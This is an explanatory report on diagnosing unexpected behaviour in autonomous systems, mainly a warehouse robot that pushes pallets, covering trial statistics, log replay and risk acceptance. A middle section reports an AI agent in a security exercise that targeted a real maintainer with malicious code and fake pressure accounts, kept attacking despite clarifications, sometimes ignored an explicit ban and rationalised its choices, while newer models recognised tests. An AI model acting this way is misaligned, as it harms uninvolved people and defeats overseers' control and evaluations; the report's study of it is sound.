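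Many observations don't help us choose between these explanations. For example, robots that push heavy objects tend to log wheel slip, whatever made them push. Statisticians measure how well an observation distinguishes two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is. For the wheel-slip entries the ratio is close to 1, so even a thousand of them would not help. Running the robots on the earliest software release is much more useful, because they should push almost nothing if a software change is the cause, but as often as before if most of the other explanations are true.

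### Trials with the warehouse robot

Engineers put a robot in a closed test aisle with an empty pallet ten centimetres over the line, and give it a late order. They count it as a push if the pallet moves more than two centimetres. With its normal settings, the robot pushes the pallet in 30 of 40 trials. The engineers then run 40 trials for each change in the table.

| Explanation | Prediction | Change | Pushes in 40 trials | Result |
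|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or mechanical fault | Sound parts stop the pushing | New bumper and recalibrated cameras | 29 | Eliminated |
| Software change | The earliest release does not push | The release the fleet started with | 31 | Eliminated |
| Human input | Pushing stops when nobody can send commands | Remote commands disconnected | 28 | Eliminated |
| Artefact of the test | Pushing stops in ordinary conditions | A working aisle after hours, with pallets in normal use | 27 | Eliminated |
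| Badly specified objective alone | Pushing continues whatever the bumper setting | More sensitive bumper | 0 | Eliminated |
| Interaction between planner and bumper | Changing either setting stops the pushing | More sensitive bumper | 0 | Remains |
| | | Lower penalty for waiting | 1 | |

With the sensitive bumper, the robot still touched the pallet in 28 trials but stopped each time. The penalty for waiting therefore explains why the robot came so close, and the tolerant bumper explains why it kept going. The result with the earliest release is uncomfortable for the operator because it means the robots could have been pushing pallets since they arrived.

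An engineer could fairly object that the objective was badly specified, since it included no penalty for moving a pallet. The trials can't settle that, because it is a judgement about what the specification should have contained. They show only that the penalty for waiting isn't enough by itself to cause a push. Adding a penalty for moving objects may still be the best repair, since a more sensitive bumper would also cause needless stops.

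Forty trials are too few to rule out small effects. The difference between 27 pushes and 30 is well within chance, but a real fall of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. A worn bumper might therefore make pushing slightly more common without being the main cause. Even with no pushes in 40 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Repeating trials

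In the saved footage, robots pushed on 12 of 60 passes, or 20%. If an engineer changes a setting and then sees five passes without a push, that is too few to show that the problem is solved. Even if the change did nothing, the chance of five independent passes without a push is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. It takes 14 passes to bring that chance below 5%.

With a late order, the robot pushes about 75% of the time, so the chance of seeing no push in three trials is below 2%. It therefore helps to find conditions that make the behaviour common before testing explanations for it. The engineers should also alternate settings between trials. If they tested one setting all morning and the other all afternoon, they could mistake the effect of a draining battery for the effect of the setting.

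### Replaying logs and comparing versions

Before moving a robot, engineers can feed the recorded sensor readings into the same software on a test computer and check that it produces the same route. They can then change one input, such as the order's deadline, and see whether the route changes. A replay can also show whether the software located the pallet wrongly, or located it correctly and planned a tight route past it. The same distinction matters for robotaxis that pass stopped school buses, because failing to recognise a bus and failing to wait for it need different repairs.

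A replay is limited because its recorded readings don't change when the software makes a different decision. If the altered software stops the robot short of the pallet, the recording will still show the pallet sliding away, and the rest of the replay is meaningless. Engineers then need a simulator to work out what would have happened. Some software also depends on random numbers or the exact timing of messages, so a replay may differ from the original event even when nobody has changed anything.

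Comparing versions is most useful when a behaviour began recently. Suppose the earliest release did not push, and engineers have made 64 changes since. They could test a version with only the first 32 changes, then keep halving the group that must contain the cause. Six comparisons would identify the change, although each would need enough trials to allow for chance. If the pushing required two changes together, this search would find only the later one, and the engineers might mistake it for the whole cause.

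The search works badly for a neural network because retraining can change millions of internal values at once, so there is no list of separate changes to divide. Versions may also respond differently to being tested, a problem that affected the investigation of a software agent described below.

### Changing conditions in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can rerun the same approach to the pallet and change only the pallet's weight, its position or a software setting. This is quick and safe, but changing one factor at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose the engineers start with a low penalty for waiting and a sensitive bumper, and the system pushes the pallet in none of 40 runs. Raising only the penalty still produces no pushes, and making only the bumper more tolerant produces one. Neither change looks important by itself, but making both produces 30 pushes.

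When a behaviour may depend on several settings together, engineers can run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes one that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity to do something unsafe across 1,800 runs of software agents. The agents caused effects outside their permitted scope only when the constraints were weakened and they had such an opportunity. But ten settings with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually need some evidence about which settings to test together.

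A simulator can also contain the same mistake that investigators are looking for. The warehouse's safety analysis treated objects on the floor as fixed. If the simulator's designers did the same, the simulated pallet will never move, and engineers may conclude that a robot can't push one. They should first check that the simulator reproduces the pushes on film, including how far each pallet slid. Even if it does, it may be wrong about a wetter floor or a heavier load.

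### Looking inside a learned model

If the robot's planner were a neural network, there might be no readable penalty for waiting, and engineers would have to study the network's internal values. Ahmed and colleagues linked such values to concepts like "gripper near the bowl". Engineers might similarly find a pattern in the values that appears when a pallet juts into the lane.

A pattern can be present in the network without affecting what the robot does. The network might encode a pallet's size but not use it to choose a route. Engineers can check by suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the pushing stops. They should also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength, because disturbing almost any part of a network may change how the robot moves. The method requires access to the network. Because people choose which concepts to look for, it is safest to treat a finding as a new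 explanation to test on the robot.

### The humanoid that thrashed on a crane

In July 2025, a video spread of a Unitree humanoid robot hanging from a small crane and thrashing its arms and legs, as if fighting to get free, until the crane fell over. According to Futurism, Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK, whose team was running the robot, explained: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

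A full-body policy is a control program that coordinates the robot's limbs. If it corrects the robot's balance by pressing the feet against the floor, those corrections will achieve nothing in the air, and the program may keep commanding larger ones. Liv didn't describe this mechanism, but it would explain the thrashing. It also fits the published set-up instructions for Unitree robots in *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, where the user starts motion control only after lowering the hoisted robot until its feet can touch the ground.

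On this account, people started a program in conditions it was not made for, and the robot could have thrashed without any broken parts. Engineers could test this by running the same program at reduced power, several times with the feet on the floor and several times with them just above it. Thrashing only in the air would support Liv's account, while thrashing in both positions would point to a fault in the robot or the program.

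Nobody appears to have published such a test or the robot's logs, so the explanation depends mainly on Liv's account. Liv was well placed to know what the team had run, but also wanted the video to go viral to pay for repairs. Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified the footage and that some viewers suspected a stunt. The reports also disagree about the robot's model, which Futurism identifies as a G1 and Ngo as the larger H1.

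People often confuse this event with a similar one at a Chinese factory that May, when a suspended H1 flailed at two workers. heise online's *Malfunction* says that some viewers saw the robot as an aggressive living thing, and suggests that a coding error was more likely. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports another theory, that a tether at the robot's head upset its balance and made it react as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed either explanation.

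Liv's explanation may not apply to the factory. According to Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025), the robot stopped moving once a worker pulled the crane back and left the robot hanging in the air. If lifting the robot stopped it, lack of contact with the ground is a poor explanation for the flailing. But heise online reports that an engineer switched the robot off, so the lifting may have had no effect. A power log with accurate times would show which account is right.

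Both events can be explained without aggression, but that doesn't make the robots safe. An H1 can injure someone just as badly while trying to regain its balance.

### Replaying an attack by a software agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published a much fuller investigation of a software agent. The setting was entirely digital, but investigators could use the same method on a robot if they can restart its software from a saved state.

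In July 2026, UK AISI gave several AI models internet access and a security exercise in which they had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the models, did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

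The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In a passage that Willison quotes from its first report, AISI said it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real. If the model attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

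UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the replay that tested this, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people.

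The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access answered its commands, so the replay could not harm anyone. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and varied which clarifications they included. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

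After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued to prepare or attempt an attack in every trial. The researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

The mistake about the maintainer was therefore not necessary for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three trials in which the model ignored an explicit ban, which is a serious failure. But the ban stopped the attack in the other 22 trials, whereas 16 statements of fact had not stopped any attacks. This is the largest effect in the experiment, and it suggests that the attack depended much more on what the model was told to do than on what it was told about its target. Operators would normally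 put such a ban in the agent's main instructions, where it might have a different effect.

The replay did not test another possible cause, which is that the original tasks had no apparent solution because AISI had set them up incorrectly. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this "pushed" the models towards more transgressive methods. The clarifications covered the maintainer and the value of attacking, but not whether the exercise had a legitimate solution. A factorial version of the replay could have tested this by giving the model both solvable and unsolvable tasks, each with and without the clarifications.

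Another question is why an agent could reach real people at all. Bouke writes the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt take effect. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the surroundings let the attempt take effect. The AISI replay investigated a, whereas cutting off internet access would have reduced b. In the warehouse, a is the chance that a robot presses on a pallet and b is the chance that the pallet moves. a and b aren't fully independent, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings allow.

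Järviniemi and colleagues also compared versions in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later model Opus 5.5 in none. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in attempts came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The same problem would arise with a robot that learned to tell a test aisle from a working one.

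### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Investigators can ask some AI systems to explain their actions in ordinary language, but a model can generate a plausible explanation without reporting the process that caused the action. An investigator who relied on Mythos 5's answers in the AISI replay would have expected it to stop.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared often answered yes and attacked anyway. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

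Many of the reasons that Mythos 5 gave did not support its conclusions. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted in the exercise. Human programmers who use these assistants commonly keep such files too, so the file is little evidence either way. The model also argued that the exercise must have a solution and so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it was supposed to establish. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

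The answers became less accurate as the attack went on. In the 25 trials with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the person was simulated. They had another AI model assess what Mythos 5 had observed in the meantime. In 18 trials, that model judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the evidence neutral in six trials and supportive of a link in one.

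Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no details of the training. The term describes a bias in the model's output, not an observed motive.

These accounts are still useful. The researchers relied heavily on the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts, and say they could not have understood the incident without it. It gave them explanations to test, including the mistaken idea that the maintainer was simulated.

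The warehouse operator could treat a robot's account in the same way. Suppose a newer robot, asked why it pushed a pallet, says it was tidying the aisle. If so, it should also straighten pallets that aren't in its way. Engineers can test this by leaving a pallet overhanging a lane the robot has no reason to enter and seeing whether the robot goes over to move it.

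## Testing whether the behaviour reveals a new capability

The trials in the closed aisle showed why the robots push pallets. Every trial used the same kind of pallet, empty and in the same position, so they did not show how heavy a load a robot can move or what else it might push. The operator needs to know both, because the safety analysis has to cover what the robots can do as well as what they have done so far.

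A capability differs from a lucky accident in that it recurs, still works when conditions change, and helps the machine do its job. A robot might swerve around a spill and happen to knock a pallet into its proper bay. If engineers recreate the spill many times and the pallet never ends up there again, it was an accident. By contrast, the observed pallet-pushing recurred in 30 of 40 trials and helps get late orders out.

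Whether the system can repeat the behaviour matters most for safety. A robot that can repeatedly tip over a rack has a dangerous capability, even though no task requires it. Testing under different conditions shows how widely the behaviour might spread. How useful the behaviour is helps predict whether it will last, because engineers who tune or retrain a fleet for faster deliveries may strengthen any behaviour that saves time.

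### How many trials are enough

Suppose engineers want to know whether a robot pushes an overhanging pallet 5% or 50% of the time. They run a fixed number of trials and conclude that the rate is 50% if the number of pushes reaches a threshold they chose in advance. The table shows how often they would be wrong.

| Trials | Pushes needed to conclude 50% | Chance of error if the rate is 50% | Chance of error if the rate is 5% |
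|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or more | 19% | 2.3% |
| 11 | 3 or more | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Eleven is the smallest number of trials that keeps the chance of each error below 5%. Closer rates take many more trials to tell apart. Distinguishing 40% from 50% with the same confidence takes more than 250.

The push that started the investigation does not count towards the total, because the supervisor would have seen the same footage whether pushes were common or rare.

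Each trial should also start from the same state. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of 240 testing practices, describes repeated runs with the same software version, configuration and initial memory. If a warehouse robot updates its map after moving a pallet and engineers do not reset the map, they are testing a slightly different robot each time.

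A capability can be important even if it appears at a low rate. If the fleet passes overhanging pallets 1,000 times a day, a 5% rate means 50 pushes a day. A single well-recorded push also disproves the claim that robots cannot move pallets. But the operator needs many trials before relying on the behaviour or to show that it has stopped.

### Finding the limits

A friction calculation gives engineers a limit to test. However strong its motors are, a robot can push no harder than its wheels can grip. If the wheels have a coefficient of friction w and the pallet has a coefficient p, a robot with total mass M can slide a pallet with a mass of up to

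m = (w/p) × M.

With w = 0.7 and p = 0.4, an empty 150-kilogram robot can slide about 260 kilograms. When it carries 150 kilograms of goods, it can slide about 525 kilograms. Engineers who tested only empty robots would set the limit at half its true value.

| Pallet | Robot with its load | Floor under the wheels | Calculated limit | Pushes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 150 kg | Dry | 260 kg | 14 |
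| 400 kg | 150 kg | Dry | 260 kg | 0 |
| 400 kg | 300 kg | Dry | 525 kg | 13 |
| 400 kg | 300 kg | Wet | 225 kg | 0 |

These invented results agree with the calculation, which helps because 20 trials without a push are, on their own, consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. They also reveal another weakness in the bumper. Its software detects sudden jolts, but a robot that is already touching the pallet builds up pressure gradually. The bumper therefore doesn't register a collision at the force needed to move 400 kilograms, although engineers expected it to. As the robot slows, its speed controller raises the motor power until the pallet moves or the wheels slip.

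Engineers should then replace the pallet with other things that might stand at the edge of a lane, such as a stepladder, a wheeled cage or a dummy of a crouching person. The robot has a separate detector for people, so it may stop for a dummy in plain view but still push a pallet into a dummy hidden behind it.

They should also check how the behaviour combines with the system's other skills. After a successful push, the mapping software marks the lane as clear and the scheduler sends more robots through it. So one robot with a late order could reopen an aisle to the whole fleet after staff had closed it with a loaded pallet. A trial with a single robot that does not share its map would miss this. Richard and colleagues cite a digital parallel from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). An attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each complied less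 than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

### Hide-and-seek and winter cooling

A repeatable, useful behaviour can still depend on a quirk of its surroundings. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Nobody rewarded the agents for using these objects, but hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter.

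This "box surfing" won games, but it worked only because the simulator let an agent propel itself while standing on a box it was holding. The researchers also tested whether the agents' learning carried over to five other tasks, such as counting objects and building to a plan. On three of the five, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and scored higher than agents with other prior training or none. This result is modest given how inventive their play looked, which is a good reason to test for transfer instead of assuming it.

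Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI system that directly controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. They quote an operator who was amazed that the system had learned to exploit winter conditions by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. They report overall energy savings of around 30%, but not how much of this came from the winter behaviour.

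### Untrained behaviour in learned robots

Developers of learned robot policies now advertise behaviour that they did not deliberately train. In April 2026 the company Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a model that can control several types of robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. Most of the company's folding recordings came from smaller, lighter robots, and none came from these arms.

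The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced people, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, controlled them remotely for three trials each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. One of these figures must be slightly wrong, because 80.6% is not a whole number of successes in 30 trials. Ai and colleagues do not state in the text how many attempts the model made. Eight successes in ten would fit a true rate from about 44% to 97%, while 24 in 30 would narrow the range to about 61% to 92%.

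How the model folded is more informative than the success rate, because it shows that the model adapted the skill to a different body. Human operators had often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth with the smaller robots, but on the industrial arms the model gripped from directly above, which suited their shape better. Across the experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks and were between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

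Establishing that a task was unfamiliar is harder. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's web article accompanying the paper, describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Without help, the robot completed only part of the task, but it did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. After a lot of searching, the company found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It described these as quite different from what its robot did.

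The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to loading a sweet potato. The search therefore did not rule out similar examples. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills.

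A copied skill can be just as dangerous as an invented one, but knowing where the skill came from helps engineers predict what else the robot might do. If the robot copied a recording, its ability may extend only to similar appliances, but if it combined several skills, engineers should expect it to combine them in other ways that nobody has seen.

Removing recordings and retraining the model can help identify the origin of a behaviour. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, the model performed substantially worse on several short, unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% reduced performance much less. This suggests that the new skills depended on variety in the training data. To settle the question about the air fryer, the company would have to remove the air-fryer recordings and retrain the model.

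*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from another company, Generalist, describes behaviour closer to the pallet-pushing. A robot learned from five minutes of human demonstrations to put a block into a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper and sometimes put it back, though nobody had demonstrated this. Another version, trained to sweep a block with a brush, swept with a banana when given one, and used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

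Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes from the original training data for similar activities and, to the best of its knowledge, found no dustpan used this way. The search compared text descriptions, so it could miss a person lifting crumbs with a dustpan if the description said only "cleaning the kitchen". Generalist also does not report how many trials it ran for the banana, the dustpan or the paper. Its 59% average success rate comes from ten other tasks, each of which it had demonstrated to the robot once.

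The same imbalance appears in Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026. The company counted more than 1,800 consecutive block-packing runs and 86 consecutive shirt-folding runs without human intervention. It did not count improvised recoveries, such as a robot pushing a slipping washer partway into a slot to get a better grip. Generalist says these recoveries were well outside the training data, but that data includes half a million hours of people handling objects, so it probably contains many examples of people adjusting their grip. The earlier post *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* says the company used different people and places for its general and task-specific training data. That separation keeps the same recording from appearing in both sets, though both could still include the same kinds of action.

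Google DeepMind has also reported skills moving between robots. Its 2025 announcement of Gemini Robotics 1.5 said that tasks shown in training only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, also worked on Apollo, a humanoid.

Some capabilities are discovered only when somebody connects a model to a robot. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were very good after five iterations.

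How a model is connected to a robot can determine whether a test reveals a capability. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 25% of the time on a simple object-selection test when it chose ready-made movements from written descriptions, but 90% of the time on a harder version when it worked directly from camera images. An engineer who had tried only the written descriptions would have badly underestimated the model. A failed test therefore shows only that the system failed under those conditions, and a warehouse that replaces its planner with a general-purpose model should test it in more than one way.

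### What a new capability does to the safety case

The warehouse's engineers based their safety argument partly on the claim that robots never move loads. Once trials disprove that claim, every conclusion that depends on it loses its support, even if the pushing has saved hours of work and hurt nobody. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that evidence for one configuration or task cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Here, though, the robots may not have changed. Robots running the earliest software release also pushed pallets, so the claim was probably false from the start.

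Engineers have to find every place where they relied on the claim and repeat the analysis. They had considered the force of a robot striking someone, but not of a robot pressing a pallet against someone. A loaded robot can push with about 2,060 newtons, according to the friction calculation. Sliding a 400-kilogram pallet takes about 1,570 newtons, which leaves 490 to press on a person trapped between the pallet and a wall. Sliding an empty 25-kilogram pallet takes only about 100, which leaves 1,960, roughly the weight of a 200-kilogram object. Restricting robots to light pallets as a precaution could therefore make this hazard worse.

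Engineers also have to reanalyse stability, because a tall stack of drums that is safe when stationary may shift when the pallet slides, turns or catches on a joint in the floor. They have to reconsider fire exits and the aisles that staff close with pallets, too. The risk assessment covers how likely each kind of harm is and whether it is acceptable.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that more capable robots need a more precise idea of what counts as safe. For the warehouse, this could mean replacing a claim about actions, such as "robots do not push pallets", with one about effects, such as a limit on the force a robot exerts on anything it touches. The limit would also cover stepladders, cages and objects nobody has thought of.

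### Adopting, confining or removing the capability

Discovering a new capability is not in itself a reason to remove it. Richard and colleagues write that emergence is not necessarily a failure, since people often build systems of several AI agents precisely for their flexible problem-solving. They say, citing a 2020 paper by Wojton, Porter and Dennis, that testers must show that desirable emergent behaviour is reliable and that undesirable behaviour remains unlikely. The standard is sensible, but many of the methods they suggest for meeting it are new, and nobody has validated them under military conditions.

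If the warehouse adopts the capability, pushing becomes an official function with its own specification, sensors and tests. Blocked lanes would cause fewer delays, and staff would know what the robots might do. But the robots would need a way to check the space behind a pallet, which may cost more than asking someone to move it. Engineers would also need about 300 pushes without a problem to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 goes wrong, and they would have to repeat this for each set of conditions in which they intend to rely on the behaviour. Staff may also become careless about where they leave pallets if they know robots will move them, so the robots would push more often than they did in the trials.

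Restricting the capability keeps some of its benefit and leaves the operator less to prove. The operator might allow pushing only in aisles closed to people, below a set speed and force. Google similarly restricted its AI cooling system by checking the AI's instructions against safety limits twice, once in the cloud and once at the data centre, and by letting operators take back control at any time. The system could still take advantage of cold weather within those limits.

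Confinement works best when engineers can state the limits precisely and enforce them outside the software that produced the behaviour. For example, "do not push in aisle 7" is easier to check than "push only when it is safe". Even a precise limit can fail if the robot's position estimate is wrong or somebody enters a closed aisle, so the safety case must still cover the robot's ability to move loads.

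Removing the behaviour is the simplest choice when its benefit is small. The more sensitive bumper stopped the pushing in all 40 trials, and the operator could keep using pallets as barriers if further trials with heavy pallets gave the same result. However, the robots would stop needlessly more often. The setting also removes only the behaviour, because the motors and wheels can still move a pallet, and a later update might restore the old setting. A permanent cap on motor force would be harder to undo. But if the robots need 300 newtons to climb the warehouse's ramps, a cap at that level would prevent them from pushing a 400-kilogram pallet while still letting them slide one of about 75 kilograms.

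The behaviour is harder to remove from a learned policy, which may have no single setting to change. Generalist found that improvisation became stronger with less task-specific training, so more training on the approved method might suppress it. That could also suppress useful recoveries, such as freeing a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips. Generalist calls emergent behaviour a strength but "also at times a liability". Engineers would have to repeat all the trials after retraining, because a robot that no longer pushes pallets might still push cages.

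The warehouse operator would probably do best to fit the sensitive bumper now and consider adopting the pushing later. The pushing saves a few minutes on late orders, but adopting it would require new sensors and hundreds of trials. If needless stops cost more than expected, the operator can deliberately design a pushing function that detects people behind the pallet.

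## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The more sensitive bumper would make the warehouse robots stop needlessly, so a manager may reasonably ask whether the pushing is dangerous enough to justify the extra stops. To answer, engineers have to estimate how often the pushing would injure somebody, and the operator has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### Severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm

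Engineers usually estimate a rate of harm by multiplying several simpler quantities. Betschinske and colleagues describe the version in ISO 21448, which in slightly simplified notation is

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S).

R is how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, and A is the resulting rate of harm. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it could hurt somebody. P(C) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S) is the probability that the resulting harm is as severe as the kind under study.

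Suppose the fleet pushes 40 pallets a month, and somebody is behind the pallet in 1% of pushes. That person cannot get clear 25% of the time, and is seriously injured in 20% of those cases. That gives 40 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02 serious injuries a month, or about one every four years. Working backwards, if the operator will tolerate no more than one serious injury in 20 years, the fleet can push only about eight pallets a month.

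The multiplication is easy to get wrong when the quantities depend on each other. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning from Putze and others that an automated system can influence the situations it gets into. In the warehouse, 11 of the 12 recorded pushes happened on late orders, which come at busy times and account for only a quarter of all passes. If somebody is behind the pallet on 3% of those passes and 0.33% of the others, the average is 1% over all passes but about 2.8% over pushes. Using the 2.8% figure raises the expected rate to one serious injury every 18 months.

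### Where scoring tables mislead

Many companies replace the probabilities with scores, say from 1 to 4 for severity, exposure and difficulty of avoidance, and multiply them. Scores are quick to assign and help engineers sort a long list of familiar hazards. But a hazard with severity 4 and exposure 1 gets the same product as one with severity 2 and exposure 2. If each step on the scale represents a tenfold increase, the first hazard is ten times as risky as the second.

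New behaviour is also hard to score because nobody has records to base a score on. An analyst who has seen twelve pushes may enter "rare" for exposure when in fact nobody was looking for them. The table then shows this guess the same way as a score based on ten years of accident reports. It would be more honest to enter a range, such as 1 to 3, and check whether the decision changes within it.

Avoidance is the score most likely to be too optimistic. People can step away from a robot they see coming, but someone crouching behind a pallet may not know that the robot is there. Betschinske and colleagues explain that, under ISO 21448, engineers need not pursue a behaviour further if each of its hazards is either generally controllable or harmless. Engineers who hastily note that "staff can move aside" might therefore drop the pushing from the list before anyone has estimated its risk.

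### When a safety claim fails before anyone is hurt

An operator can learn that its safety case is wrong before anyone is injured by tracking safety performance indicators (SPIs), which UL 4600 requires for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers have to correct the argument that relied on it.

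For example, the warehouse's safety case might include the claim "robots do not move the pallets that staff use as barriers". A suitable SPI would be the number of barrier pallets that robots move more than two centimetres, with a threshold of zero. One such push would disprove the claim, even if it happened at night in an empty building. Deliveries per hour might be useful to the manager, but it would not be an SPI because no safety claim depends on it.

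Other claims allow a certain number of events. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not necessarily disprove the claim, since it may be the one the budget allows. Suppose the fleet has driven only 10 million kilometres, so the budget allows 0.1 incidents on average. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one incident by then is about 10%, so one incident is a reason to investigate but does not prove the claim false. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so after a second incident the engineers should stop believing the claim.

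SPIs work only for claims that are written down and measurable. The warehouse operator had relied on pallets staying put without measuring whether they did. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides on UL 4600, list three questions for SPIs: whether the system's behaviour is safe, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. The third is the most useful for behaviour nobody has predicted. For instance, an operator could set an expected range for motor current beside the racks and investigate readings outside it without first deciding what might cause them.

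Once a claim has failed, an operator can legitimately relax the SPI's threshold only if new evidence supports the weaker claim. Changing "no barrier pallets moved" to "no more than 50 a month" would satisfy the SPI again, but it would not make staff working behind the barriers any safer.

### How little a harmless record proves

The manager's best argument for leaving the robots alone is that twelve pushes have hurt nobody. To see how much this proves, suppose each push has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of n pushes in a row without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

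If p is large, a long harmless run is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Events without harm | 95% upper bound on harm per event | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
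| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twelve harmless pushes rule out only harm rates above about 22% per push. Even after 300 harmless pushes, a rate of up to 1% would still be possible. At 40 pushes a month, a 1% rate would mean an average of 0.4 harmful outcomes a month, or nearly five a year.

The bound is the highest rate that the record cannot exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. Engineers may have other grounds for confidence, such as a locked gate that keeps people out of the aisle. But the argument for safety then depends on the gate, so they should test it.

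Waiting for a longer record is seldom practical. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in 20 years, the operator would need about 60 years without harm, with pushing at its present rate. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. Koopman and Wagner point out that even ten million test miles without a serious incident would be only a hundredth of the number needed to show that a car is as safe as a typical human driver.

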